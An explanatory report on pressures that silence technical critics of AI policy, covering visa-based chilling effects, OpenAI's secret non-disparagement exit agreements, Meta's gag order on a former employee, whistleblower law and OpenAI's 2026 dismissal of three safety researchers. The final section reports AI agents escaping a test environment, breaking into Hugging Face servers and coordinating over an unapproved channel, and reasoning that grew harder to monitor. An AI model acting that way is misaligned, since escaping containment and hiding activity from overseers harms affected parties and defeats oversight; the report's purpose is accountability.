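# Conditions that let independent technical voices criticize AI policy

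## Who criticizes AI policy from technical knowledge, and what can stop them

Emma Briant, a British scholar of propaganda at the University of Notre Dame, told a US court under oath in 2026 that she censors herself in her writing and public talks. She lives in the United States on a visa and fears that the government will detain or deport her over her work. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia cited her declaration in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026) as evidence that an immigration policy had silenced people who study online platforms.

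An independent technical voice is a person or group with expert knowledge of AI systems whose public statements are not controlled by the government or company they are judging. They matter because AI policy, whether set by a government or by a company for itself, rests on risk assessments, which are reasoned estimates of what harm a system or policy could cause and how likely that harm is. Officials and executives get some of these estimates wrong. Outsiders who understand the technology can point out the errors if they can bear the consequences of speaking, but the errors may go uncorrected if they stay quiet.

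An expert's independence depends on what they are criticizing. An engineer at an AI company may be free to criticize a government's export rules but not the employer's newest model. Briant's field only overlaps with AI, but platform research has produced unusually detailed sworn evidence of experts falling silent, and the same mechanism applies to people who study AI systems.

### The kinds of critic

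Five groups supply most of the technical criticism. They differ in what they can see and in who can make them regret speaking.

| Critic | What they can see | Whom they depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Company researchers | Unreleased models, training methods, internal test results and incidents | The employer, for salary and shares |
| External evaluators: outside organisations that test a company's models or investigate its incidents | Whatever the company opens to them, sometimes before release | The company, for access; clients or donors, for money |
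| Academics | Released models, published research, any company data they can obtain | The university and grant-givers; for foreigners, also the immigration authorities |
| Engineers in civil society | Public products, which they test from outside, and reports from people the products affect | Foundations and other donors |
| Government scientists | Confidential company filings and classified material | Ministers and agency heads |

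The best-informed people tend to depend on the company or ministry they would have to criticize. A company researcher may know that a model failed a safety test, while an academic can only suspect it from the released product. So a country can have many outspoken professors and still lack the most important criticism.

Rank within a group matters too. Nature Research Intelligence asked more than 6,000 researchers published in high-impact journals how much their institution influences the direction of their research. Scientific American charted the answers in *See how academic freedom is changing around the world*. Researchers with more than 50 publications were the most likely to report complete autonomy, and those with ten or fewer were the most likely to report moderate influence. These answers suggest that junior researchers have less room to defy an institution, though the question was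 about choosing topics and didn't measure withheld criticism.

### Four pressures

State pressure is the use of public power against a critic, such as a subpoena, a police case, an order to remove a post or a disciplinary proceeding at a university. The critic may have to spend time and pay legal fees, and could lose a job or, in extreme cases, their freedom. Outsiders can usually see formal acts because these leave written records, but they rarely learn of a warning by telephone.

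The Stanford Internet Observatory, a university programme that studied disinformation, came under formal pressure in 2023, when a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives subpoenaed it. The committee's chairman called its research "the censorship of disfavored speech", and the committee believed the researchers had colluded with federal agencies to suppress Americans' posts. The observatory also faced a private lawsuit. It lost its funding and its leadership and then wound down. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia attributed this to the combined effect of the inquiry, the document demands and the litigation. The judge took that account from press coverage and gave it as background, so it is weaker evidence than a finding made after trial.

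Universities can themselves put pressure on critics. In Hungary under Viktor Orbán, according to Verfassungsblog, public and private universities warned critical academics, usually through disciplinary proceedings, and the courts did not prevent dismissals. Pradhan reports in *Why India's academic freedom is at stake* that South Asian University in New Delhi sent warning notices to a doctoral student and the student's supervisor, Sasanka Perera, because the student's research proposal cited an interview in which the linguist Noam Chomsky criticized Prime Minister Narendra Modi's policies. Perera resigned in protest. Pradhan interprets this as state pressure, but a university may act on its own guess about what a government would dislike, without receiving any order.

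Employment contracts are the hardest of the four pressures for outsiders to see, since a contract can forbid any mention of its own existence. When a departing researcher says nothing, outsiders can't tell whether the researcher is content or bound by a contract. In a non-disclosure agreement, a person promises not to reveal specified information, and companies have ordinary reasons to ask for one, such as protecting trade secrets. A non-disparagement agreement goes further by barring the person from criticizing the company, even truthfully. The employer drafts both agreements and can threaten anyone who breaks them with a lawsuit or the loss of vested equity, meaning shares or profit units that the employee has already earned.

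Critics who depend on a company, foundation or government agency for funding may temper their criticism without ever being threatened, because the funder could withdraw support after an unwelcome finding. They could lose salaries, students' positions and access to computing power. The public may hear of a cancelled grant but not of an application that a researcher decided not to write. Cancelled grants sometimes reach the courts. In May 2026, in *Thakur v. Trump*, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, partly upheld and partly reversed an injunction that had ordered three US agencies to reinstate research grants to University of California researchers. The agencies had terminated the grants under executive orders.

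Immigration status gives a government power over foreigners that it lacks over citizens. Foreign critics can lose the right to enter, work or stay in the country, and with it their home and career. Officials have wide discretion and seldom publish individual visa decisions, so outsiders mostly see the cases that the government chooses to announce. This pressure also affects citizens who work with foreigners. Protect Democracy (2026) and the Knight First Amendment Institute allege, in a complaint filed for the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, that Rebekah Tromble, an American professor, turned down at least half a dozen speaking invitations to protect her noncitizen students and collaborators.

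Government pressure on a group can lead to pressure from its funders, without any official having to approach them. After the State Department barred the head of the Global Disinformation Index, a nonprofit that rates news sites, from entering the country, one of the group's funders asked it to take the funder's logo off its website, according to the same complaint.

### The chilling effect

Lawyers speak of a chilling effect when people, including those never punished, withhold lawful speech for fear of punishment. A few visible examples and some doubt about who comes next are enough to cause it. In *Defending Researchers*, a letter to colleagues, Briant wrote that the government had acted against four researchers, and added, "We all get the message." AoIR, the professional association of internet researchers, emphasized the doubt in its *Statement of Support for Coalition for Independent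 Technology Research* (2026). It said the visa policy gives no clear criteria for who counts as "complicit in censorship", so scholars second-guess work that may be entirely lawful. A precise rule would frighten fewer people, because most could check that they were complying with it.

In US courts, a plaintiff cannot sue over a chilling effect unless the fear behind it is reasonable. The government's lawyers argued that the coalition had shown only "ipse dixit anxiety", a fear resting on its members' own say-so. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia disagreed, because the State Department had already acted against the leaders of two member organisations and had announced that it was ready to extend its list, so the fear was not speculative for people doing the same work.

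Measuring how much researchers hold back is much harder than showing that some do. Unwritten articles can't be counted, and researchers who change topics often keep publishing. According to the complaint, one member of the coalition, a research director with permanent residence, moved from content moderation to topics that seemed more politically neutral. The number of papers that person published might not have changed. At least one foreign collaborator of J. Nathan Matias, a computer scientist at Cornell University, decided to stop answering policymakers' questions about their work, and the policymakers would have no way to know what they missed.

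The most frightened people are also missing from the evidence. Protect Democracy and its co-counsel interviewed some noncitizens who did not want the complaint to describe their experiences, even anonymously. Such omissions lower any count of people silenced by fear. The count can also be too high, because researchers drop topics when funding moves or the question goes stale, and people who are suing have a reason to blame the defendant. Withdrawn names are firmer evidence because others can check them. The coalition's noncitizen members declined to sign its report on the state of their field, and several members asked it to remove their names from its website. These acts show that people withdrew, but the reason still has to come from the people themselves.

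### What each kind of evidence can establish

Court records vary in strength as evidence. A complaint contains one side's allegations. A declaration is stronger because a witness makes it under oath and can be questioned about it. A ruling adds a judge's conclusion, though its weight depends on the stage of the case. The July 2026 opinion answered a preliminary motion, so the judge decided only that the coalition was likely to win. Lawsuits can also bring out internal government memoranda, which show the reasons officials gave one another. But court records overrepresent people who have lawyers and the courage to sue.

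A leaked contract shows exactly what signers promised and the penalty for breaking that promise, better than any testimony could. It cannot show that the clause kept anyone quiet or that the company would have enforced it. Establishing either requires testimony from someone who signed.

Of these sources, only surveys can estimate how common self-censorship is. But they are open to selection bias, meaning that the opinions they collect may not be typical. People who fear exposure may not answer, and people with a grievance may answer eagerly. Wording also matters, since "influence" from an institution can mean anything from a helpful research strategy to a threat.

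Press reports often come first and sometimes remain the only source. NPR reported on a State Department cable that told consular officers to search visa applicants' work histories for fact-checking and content moderation. The government acknowledged the cable but never released it, and the judge relied on NPR's account of the text. Such a report is much stronger evidence once the accused party has confirmed part of it. The most convincing cases combine a document that states the threat with an account from a named or sworn person who changed course because of it.

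### The Academic Freedom Index

The Academic Freedom Index (2026) is the nearest thing to a measurement for comparing countries. The University of Erlangen-Nuremberg in Germany produces it with the V-Dem Institute in Sweden. The 2026 edition rates 179 countries and territories from 0 (least free) to 1, as of the end of 2025.

*Academic Freedom Index* (Erasmus Magazine) reported the scores for the United States and several European countries, and *India's academic freedom lowest since 1900* (ThePrint, 2026) reported India's. Ranges in the table are derived from the countries' ranks.

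| Country | Score, end of 2025 | Position worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Czechia | 0.98 | Top 10% |
| Estonia | 0.97 | Top 10% |
| Belgium | 0.95 | Top 10% |
| Germany, Poland | 0.76 to 0.95 | Top 10–20% |
| France | 0.76 to 0.95 | Top 30–40% |
| Netherlands | 0.76 | Top 30–40% |
| United States | 0.40 | Bottom 30–40% |
| Hungary | 0.14 to 0.40 | Bottom 20–30% |
| India | 0.14 | Bottom 10–20% |
| China | Below 0.14 | Bottom 10% |

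Hungary's position reflects the Orbán years. Voters have since removed Orbán's party, Fidesz, from power. Table.Media's *Hungary* (May 2026) reports on disputes over how to liberalize the academic system again.

The scores come from the judgement of 2,357 experts. They rate five things on a scale from 0 to 4: freedom to research and teach, freedom to exchange and publish findings, the autonomy of universities, campus integrity (the absence of surveillance and security violations) and freedom of academic and cultural expression. Experts differ in strictness, and one may give a 2 where another gives a 3 for the same conditions. As T-invariant explained in *Academic Freedom is Eroding Even in Democracies* (2025), the statistical model adjusts for such differences. It belongs to a family known as item response theory, which treats each rating as a noisy reading of a hidden quantity. In the usual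 form of such a model, the chance that an expert gives grade k is

P(grade = k) = Φ(τₖ − βz) − Φ(τₖ₋₁ − βz)

Here z is the country's true level of freedom, the τ values are the points at which that expert moves from one grade to the next, β measures how closely the expert's ratings follow the true level, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A strict expert has high τ values. The model estimates z, β and the τ values together from more than a million data points. A Bayesian factor analysis then merges the five indicators into one score (Our World in Data, *Academic freedom index*, 2026).

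This corrects for an expert who is harsher than the rest, but not for a mistake that most of the experts share, for instance because they read the same news coverage. ThePrint noted that the project's core regional teams include no Indian academics, although the project says that researchers from each country help assess that country.

The index team gives every score an uncertainty interval and warns that where two countries' intervals overlap, nobody can say for certain which is freer. It also warns against comparing editions, because experts revise old ratings and new experts join. The 2025 edition put the United States at 0.68 for 2024, so subtracting 0.40 from that figure would give a misleading one-year fall. The decline is still steep within the 2026 edition, where the US rating for university autonomy dropped from 3.3 in 2019 to 1.7 in 2025 on the 0–4 scale. The team attributes the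 drop first to state-level measures and then, in 2025, to federal ones, including the freezing or termination of thousands of research grants.

The team also argues that autonomous universities protect individual scholars, and it reports a correlation of 0.91 between university autonomy and freedom to research and teach. Some scholars reply that autonomous universities can silence dissenters themselves, when a dominant liberal climate makes conservative academics fear for their careers. The correlation does not settle this disagreement, because it compares whole countries and because experts who think well of a country may rate it highly on both measures.

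For AI, the index is a rough guide at best. It covers universities and gives each country one score for all fields. It leaves out company researchers, external evaluators and engineers in civil society, along with the contracts they sign. A low score also does not imply a shortage of expertise. In a post quoted by ThePrint, Binay Panda, a biotechnology professor at Jawaharlal Nehru University in Delhi, remarked that China has climbed well above India in scientific productivity with less academic freedom. China may have many people who can find flaws in an AI policy, but judging by its score, those at its universities take a larger risk if they publish them.

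## OpenAI's exit agreements and the law on silencing former employees

In the spring of 2024, several senior researchers left OpenAI and said almost nothing about why. On 17 May, Piper (2024) reported one reason for their silence in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*. OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and it threatened to take back equity they had already earned if they refused.

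### How the agreement worked

OpenAI employees often receive most of their expected pay as equity and tend to think of vested equity as money they already own. But under the incorporation documents of the company that holds this equity, people who left lost their vested units unless they signed a "general release" within 60 days. Vox published these terms in a second report, five days after the first.

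A general release ordinarily waives legal claims, and someone who had read the employment terms closely would have expected to sign little else. The full document, which OpenAI presented only when people left, contained much more. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, quotes the main clauses. Signers promised, with no end date, not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI in a way calculated to harm its reputation.

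Signers also promised to keep the agreement's terms confidential "now and forever", so even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a breach. Anyone who broke these promises became liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", with no upper limit, and could lose their vested equity as well.

In practice, departing employees often had less than 60 days to sign. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit documents expired after seven days. When one person asked for another week to review them, OpenAI replied by email that they had to sign within seven days. It told another, who asked for two more weeks, that not signing "could impact your equity". California requires employers to give departing workers at least five business days to consult a lawyer about such an agreement, and a seven-day deadline barely meets that minimum.

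Most people signed. One person hired a lawyer and refused to sign, then received a different threat, that he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so employees can sell only when the company arranges a sale, known as a tender offer. Someone excluded from every tender offer owns units worth millions on paper but cannot sell them. OpenAI could exclude people this way and still truthfully say that it had never taken anyone's vested equity.

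In an example with invented figures, an engineer earns $300,000 a year and receives units worth $2.4 million that vest evenly over four years. The engineer leaves after two and a half years, having earned $750,000 in salary and $1.5 million in vested units. Refusing to sign puts the vested units, two-thirds of those earnings, at risk. The threat can deter the engineer even if OpenAI is unlikely to carry it out. At a one-in-ten chance, keeping the freedom to publish criticism has an expected cost of 0.1 × $1.5 million, or $150,000.

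Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly as it approached human-level AI, refused to sign the company's exit agreement. Christian reported in *OpenAI Employees Forced to Sign NDA Preventing Them From Ever Criticizing Company* that Kokotajlo believed he had given up a very large sum by refusing.

### The apology and the release

OpenAI first responded that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. According to Christian, when Vox asked whether this was a change of policy, the company answered only that the statement "reflects reality". On 18 May Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologized for the equity provision and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed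 it about a month earlier.

The documents that Vox then published make this ignorance hard to explain. Kwon had signed a separation letter that told a departing employee to sign the release within 60 days or lose the units. In April 2023, Altman had signed incorporation documents that gave OpenAI the power to cancel vested equity and decide who could sell it. The executives may not have read every clause, but their signatures show that the terms had reached the top of the company at least a year before the apology. OpenAI did not answer when Vox asked whether the signatures contradicted Altman's account.

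OpenAI later dropped non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released former employees from their existing promises "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticize them. It told some people by email that it did not intend to enforce the agreement at all, but released others from only two clauses. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee and head of research at the external evaluator METR, noted in a comment on the LessWrong post that the original agreement could be changed only in a document signed by both parties, and an email is not such a document. Vox also noted that OpenAI had not promised to keep tender offers open to people who refused to sign or who criticized it. A spokesperson said only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price as everyone else and that the company didn't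 expect this to change.

Some employees wanted a rule for all AI companies, not just a retraction by one. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to set up an anonymous channel for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to tolerate open criticism as long as it protected trade secrets. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law protects reports of illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal.

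In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. They alleged that the company's agreements required staff to get its consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up SEC whistleblower rewards. An SEC rule forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures. The complaint was narrower in scope than the lifetime ban, because the SEC rule protects only people who talk to the SEC.

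### Why the secrecy mattered

A non-disparagement agreement does less damage to public debate when everyone knows about it, because readers can then disregard the silence a company has paid for, much as they would disregard a paid endorsement. OpenAI's confidentiality clause kept readers from doing this. Suppose 20 safety researchers leave a company and none of them criticizes it. An outsider who assumes all 20 are free to speak will take this as reassurance from 20 well-informed people. If 18 have signed such agreements in secret, only the other two researchers' silence is evidence about the company, and the outsider can't find that out.

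Some former employees later take jobs that involve judging AI companies. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* listed more than 500 people who might have signed a non-disparagement agreement, including some in AI policy and safety evaluation at the US and British governments' AI safety institutes. Only five had publicly reported being released. The list was based on employment histories, so being on it did not show that a person had signed.

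The post modeled its remedy on the "warrant canary", a statement some companies publish saying that they have never received a secret surveillance order. If an order arrives, the company deletes the statement, and readers can infer what happened without the company telling them. Similarly, the post invited former OpenAI employees who were free to criticize the company to say so publicly, since each statement would make the silence of the others more noticeable.

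This worked in part. Three people on the original list reported that they had never signed, and Barnes reported having recently been released. A former employee from OpenAI's early years, though, said the company had lifted the promise not to criticize it but apparently not the promise to keep the agreement secret, so announcing the release looked like a breach. This person asked OpenAI for permission to discuss the release and received it. Others in the same position may have kept quiet.

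Piper thought the small number of public statements did not show how many people had been released. Piper had interviewed about half a dozen former employees before the policy changed. All of them later confirmed that OpenAI had released them, and Piper saw no sign that the company had singled them out for release. People who had signed before 2019 did not always get an email, but those Piper knew of were released when they asked. The known exceptions, who had mutual agreements, included OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and probably the OpenAI leaders who had left to found Anthropic, now a major rival.

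Another commenter found a legal weakness in the scheme. Warrant canaries work because the US government has far less power to make people lie than to make them keep quiet, but private contracts may not have that limit. A company that anticipated canaries could try to require signers to deny that the agreement existed, although a court might refuse to enforce this.

People who had signed the agreements disagreed with the post about how much the clause had restrained them. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, called the agreements highly inappropriate but argued that their effect depended on how each signer understood them, and that some may never have noticed the clause. Barnes had assumed it did not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and couldn't recall the financial penalties ever affecting a decision. Any effect on Barnes came from wanting a reputation for keeping promises, so that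 AI companies would trust METR with confidential information.

Barnes considered other pressures stronger. Ordinary confidentiality agreements already cover everything a person learns inside a company, so a ban on disparagement further restricts only criticism based on public information. Companies can also punish critics informally, by collaborating less with them or making life harder for their colleagues. And many researchers would rather be neutral experts than campaigners. If Barnes is right, OpenAI's release of its former staff restored less criticism than the headlines implied, because it freed them to comment on public information but not to disclose what they had learned inside the company.

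### Anthropic and Meta

In mid-2024 a participant in an online AI safety forum, citing private information, alleged that Anthropic had also asked at least some employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret. A current and a former employee replied that they had signed no such agreement, but the allegation was only about some of the staff. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, then confirmed part of the allegation. The company had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. McCandlish wrote that Anthropic was removing the terms, that anyone who had signed could say so, and that the company would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

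The difference between severance and equity matters to the person signing. An employee can turn down severance and be no worse off, but OpenAI threatened to take back equity that people had already earned. The difference matters less to the public, because a secret agreement misleads readers whatever the company paid for it.

OpenAI and Anthropic both backed down once their clauses became public, but Meta, the owner of Facebook, has enforced one. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a policy expert rather than an engineer, was Meta's director of global public policy until it fired her in 2017. When she left, she signed a severance agreement that forbids "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about the company. In her complaint against Meta, Wynn-Williams (2026) says she had no reasonable alternative to signing, because she still had serious health problems and needed medical cover for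 herself and her two young children.

In March 2025 Wynn-Williams published *Careless People*, a memoir that accuses Meta's executives of sexual harassment and of courting Chinese officials. Meta filed for emergency arbitration, a private procedure provided for in her severance agreement. In *Motion to Vacate Interim Arbitration Award and Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Wynn-Williams (2026) says that Meta sent notice of the hearing to an email address she had not used for years, and that she did not attend. On 12 March the arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book and making critical comments about Meta. The order also covers her lawyers. She says it left out the original agreement's exception for good-faith opinions that she offers in her later work.

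The order did not bind the publisher, and the book became a bestseller. Meta is claiming $50,000 for each breach of the severance agreement and, according to PPC Land, asked in March 2026 for a sanction of $1,500 for each violation of the order. In May 2026 Wynn-Williams sat silently on a panel at the Hay Festival, a literary event in Wales, and Meta cited that appearance when it again threatened sanctions. Wynn-Williams says the order now affects events that organisers have invited her to as a policy expert, including one on technology and AI at the University of Michigan. Wilkins (2026), in *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets*, quotes her on the effect: "So many times I go to say something and just... stop."

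Meta says that the book is false and that she is using the courts to sell it. A spokesperson told KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, that the company had fired her for "poor performance and toxic behavior" and that an investigation had found her harassment allegations unfounded. *‘Careless People’ author claims Meta surveilled her for a year* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes a Meta statement that an arbitrator had "already ruled" that the book broke the agreement. That overstates the ruling, in which an emergency arbitrator, without hearing from her, found only that Meta had shown "a likelihood of success" on its claim. The arbitration has not yet reached a final decision.

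Wynn-Williams sued in June 2026 to overturn the order and the severance agreement. At a hearing on 20 August, Meta argued that she had agreed to arbitrate such disputes when she accepted a $780,000 payout, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*. Because the order was still in force when she gave the Orwell Lecture in London on 26 November, she had to avoid speaking directly about her experience at Facebook, according to Political Quarterly's *The Modern Memory Hole*.

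### The companies' case for confidentiality

AI companies have good reasons to keep some things secret. A competitor could copy an unpublished training method, and an attacker could exploit a security flaw that a former employee described in public. Confidentiality also helps outsiders gain access to unreleased models. METR can test them only if companies trust it with what it sees, which is why Barnes valued a reputation for keeping agreements. OpenAI cited its rules on sensitive information when it dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026.

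These reasons support non-disclosure agreements. The case for non-disparagement agreements is weaker. A company that fires someone for good cause may reasonably fear a campaign of unfair complaints, and may prefer to pay the employee not to criticize it. The employee can weigh the money against the freedom to complain. Meta essentially argues that Wynn-Williams took such a deal and now wants to keep the money and break the promise.

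But a much narrower contract would meet that need. It could cover the circumstances of the dismissal while letting the signer disclose that the contract exists and use public information to criticize the company's later conduct. Defamation law already gives companies a remedy against damaging falsehoods. OpenAI stopped defending its broader version and said the language "doesn't reflect our values".

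### What US law protects

Several US laws limit what an employer can make people keep quiet about. Each protects particular kinds of speech to particular listeners.

| Law | Who can rely on it | What they may reveal | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC whistleblower rule | Anyone | Possible breaches of securities law | The SEC |
| National Labor Relations Act | Most private-sector employees, but not supervisors or managers | Pay and working conditions | Colleagues, unions, the labor board, the public |
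| California's Silenced No More Act | Workers in California | Unlawful conduct at work, such as harassment | Anyone |
| California's SB 53 | Staff who manage the gravest risks at developers of the most advanced models | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers and internal investigators |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former AI workers | Security lapses, breaches of federal law, neglected dangers to the public | Federal officials, Congress, superiors |

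The older laws have already invalidated some clauses. Wynn-Williams's motion cites a July 2024 National Labor Relations Board case that struck down a non-disparagement clause, less restrictive than hers, in another Meta separation agreement. But the National Labor Relations Act excludes managers, so a director of public policy would struggle to use it, and a senior scientist who runs a research team might too.

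SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first of these laws written for AI developers. It bars developers from adopting any contract or policy that stops protected staff from reporting a covered danger, and from retaliating against those who report one. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous internal reporting channel. The threshold is high because the danger must come from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The statute does not expressly mention former employees, the group that OpenAI's agreements silenced.

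The federal bill would fill that gap. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, introduced it in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. In *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, his office cited restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements as the reason for the bill. It would protect people who report a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if no law has been broken. It would also stop companies from using contracts to make workers waive these rights. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, twenty-two groups wrote in support to the chairman of the Senate committee in charge of the bill. In June 2026, Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, still listed referral to that committee as the latest step. If the bill does not pass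 before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Other governments are taking similar steps. The European Union has opened a channel for reporting breaches of its AI Act, and from January 2027 the British government will ban agreements that cover up harassment or discrimination. *Emily Maitlis's diary* (2026) reports that Wynn-Williams asked about employees at big technology companies who learn things that terrify them. The British ban would help them only if those things involved harassment or discrimination.

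None of these laws does much to protect a person who simply thinks a policy is wrong. Suppose a researcher in California finds that a new model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen, and managers plan to release it anyway. SB 53 protects a report to the attorney general but not a blog post about the same finding. Now suppose the researcher instead thinks the company's published safety framework tolerates too much risk. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks, so the researcher could report a breach, but a company that follows a weak framework has broken no rule. A general worry about the framework is also unlikely to count as a specific and substantial danger.

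The researcher may also believe that the company is wrong to lobby against a state law, or that the government's limits on chip exports will backfire. Whistleblower law doesn't protect the researcher in voicing these views, because there is no violation or imminent danger to report. Whether the researcher can publish them after leaving depends mostly on the exit agreement. The Right to Warn letter would have stopped companies from forbidding criticism over risks, which covers the complaint about the safety framework but not clearly the one about lobbying.

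## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026

While exit agreements restrain former employees, current employees risk their jobs. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Two of them had recently helped investigate a serious incident that OpenAI had also asked outsiders to examine. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information, but they say they were doing their jobs.

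### From the incident to the dismissals

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI asked METR to investigate. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published their findings on 26 August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They described agents coordinating the break-in over several days on a message board that OpenAI had not approved.

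Korbak was METR's technical point of contact at OpenAI for this work, and Balesni was also involved in the investigation. Wang co-led the company's programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

*The Wall Street Journal* first reported the dismissals on 1 October. By the next day, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026), there were reports that some of the material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. On 8 October the three researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. OpenAI answered on X the following morning.

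### The two accounts

OpenAI wrote of the three researchers that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (quoted in CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company gave no details of the violations.

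Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that each of the three gave a different explanation. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and that the IT department failed to remove it when she no longer needed it and asked them to. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

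| Question | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What did they do wrong? | Nothing; they followed the working norms of the time | They broke "clear policies" in a pattern of misconduct |
| Did contact with METR play a part? | Korbak says OpenAI told him so | It has not linked the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face incident |
| Why did OpenAI fire them? | Balesni says they put safety first | It could no longer trust them |
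| What happens to other staff? | They become afraid to speak | The firings had nothing to do with speaking out |

Nobody disputes that OpenAI fired all three researchers or that Korbak's work included dealing with METR. The accounts also contradict each other less than they seem to. Korbak may have been assigned to talk to METR and still have sent it something he wasn't allowed to share. OpenAI may have had a clear written policy that managers let everyone ignore. Wang's case apparently depends on a mailbox, so OpenAI could be right about one of the three and wrong about another.

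The subject of the researchers' work doesn't establish why OpenAI dismissed them. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety staff read it for signs of misbehaviour. Korbak had been investigating why this reasoning had become harder to monitor in OpenAI's Astra models. On 1 September the news site *The Information* published an article about such concerns, and the three deny leaking to it. Their knowledge could have embarrassed OpenAI, which would give it a motive to get rid of them, but any AI company would also want its staff to handle such knowledge strictly.

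Specific records would settle much of this. Korbak's messages to METR, which presumably has copies, could be compared with the policy in force when he sent them. Server logs would show whether Wang opened the executive's mailbox after her recruiting work ended, and the IT department should have her request. Balesni says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, which anyone with both versions could check. OpenAI's treatment of other employees who did the same things would be the most telling evidence. If dozens had shared similar material and kept their jobs, a breach of policy would not explain why OpenAI chose these three. A lawsuit could force the company to produce such records.

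OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its team for controlling future AI systems. According to Aschenbrenner's account, which the blogger thezvi relayed in *OpenAI #8*, the company accused him of leaking because he had sent a brainstorming document about safety to three outside researchers for comments. He said he had removed the sensitive part first and that colleagues often shared safety ideas this way. OpenAI denied firing him for raising concerns. Neither case proves the other, but in both the researchers appealed to normal practice and the company to its rules, which suggests a lasting gap between practice and rules at OpenAI.

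### Why evaluators need candid employees

An external evaluator who investigates an incident starts out knowing less than almost anyone at the company. The evaluator has to learn which logs exist, how engineers set up the system and whether anyone raised a warning. A company can answer every formal question truthfully and still leave out something important that the evaluator did not know to ask about. An engineer who worked on the system might mention that a log stopped recording for six hours, or that an earlier test went wrong in the same way.

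An example with invented figures shows how much a hint is worth. Suppose a company hands over 10,000 records of an agent's work, and in 20 of them the agent hides what it did. An evaluator who reads 200 records at random has this chance of finding at least one of the 20:

1 − (1 − 0.002)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33

Two times in three, the evaluator would find nothing and might conclude that the agent was honest. An employee who remembers which afternoon the trouble began could point to the right records in a minute. Evaluators can now use AI models to search far more records than they could read themselves, but they can search only the records the company gives them, and they need an insider to tell them if any are missing.

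Employees get little legal protection for such help. California's SB 53, for example, does not cover a conversation with METR.

### How unclear rules silence people

Even if OpenAI was right that the three had sent out documents its policy plainly barred, it might have had good reasons to keep the details private, such as protecting the former employees' privacy or the secrets in the documents. Their colleagues would then know only that a man whose job included talking to METR had been dismissed, and that he blamed his dismissal on how he had done so. Without knowing which message broke the policy, they would have to guess how cautious to be.

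An engineer who notices something odd in a test result that METR is about to rely on could write to METR directly, ask the legal department for permission, or do nothing. Writing to METR might have seemed routine before October, but now it could look like grounds for dismissal. Asking permission takes time and marks the engineer as someone with a concern. Doing nothing carries no personal risk, while the benefit of speaking would go mostly to the public.

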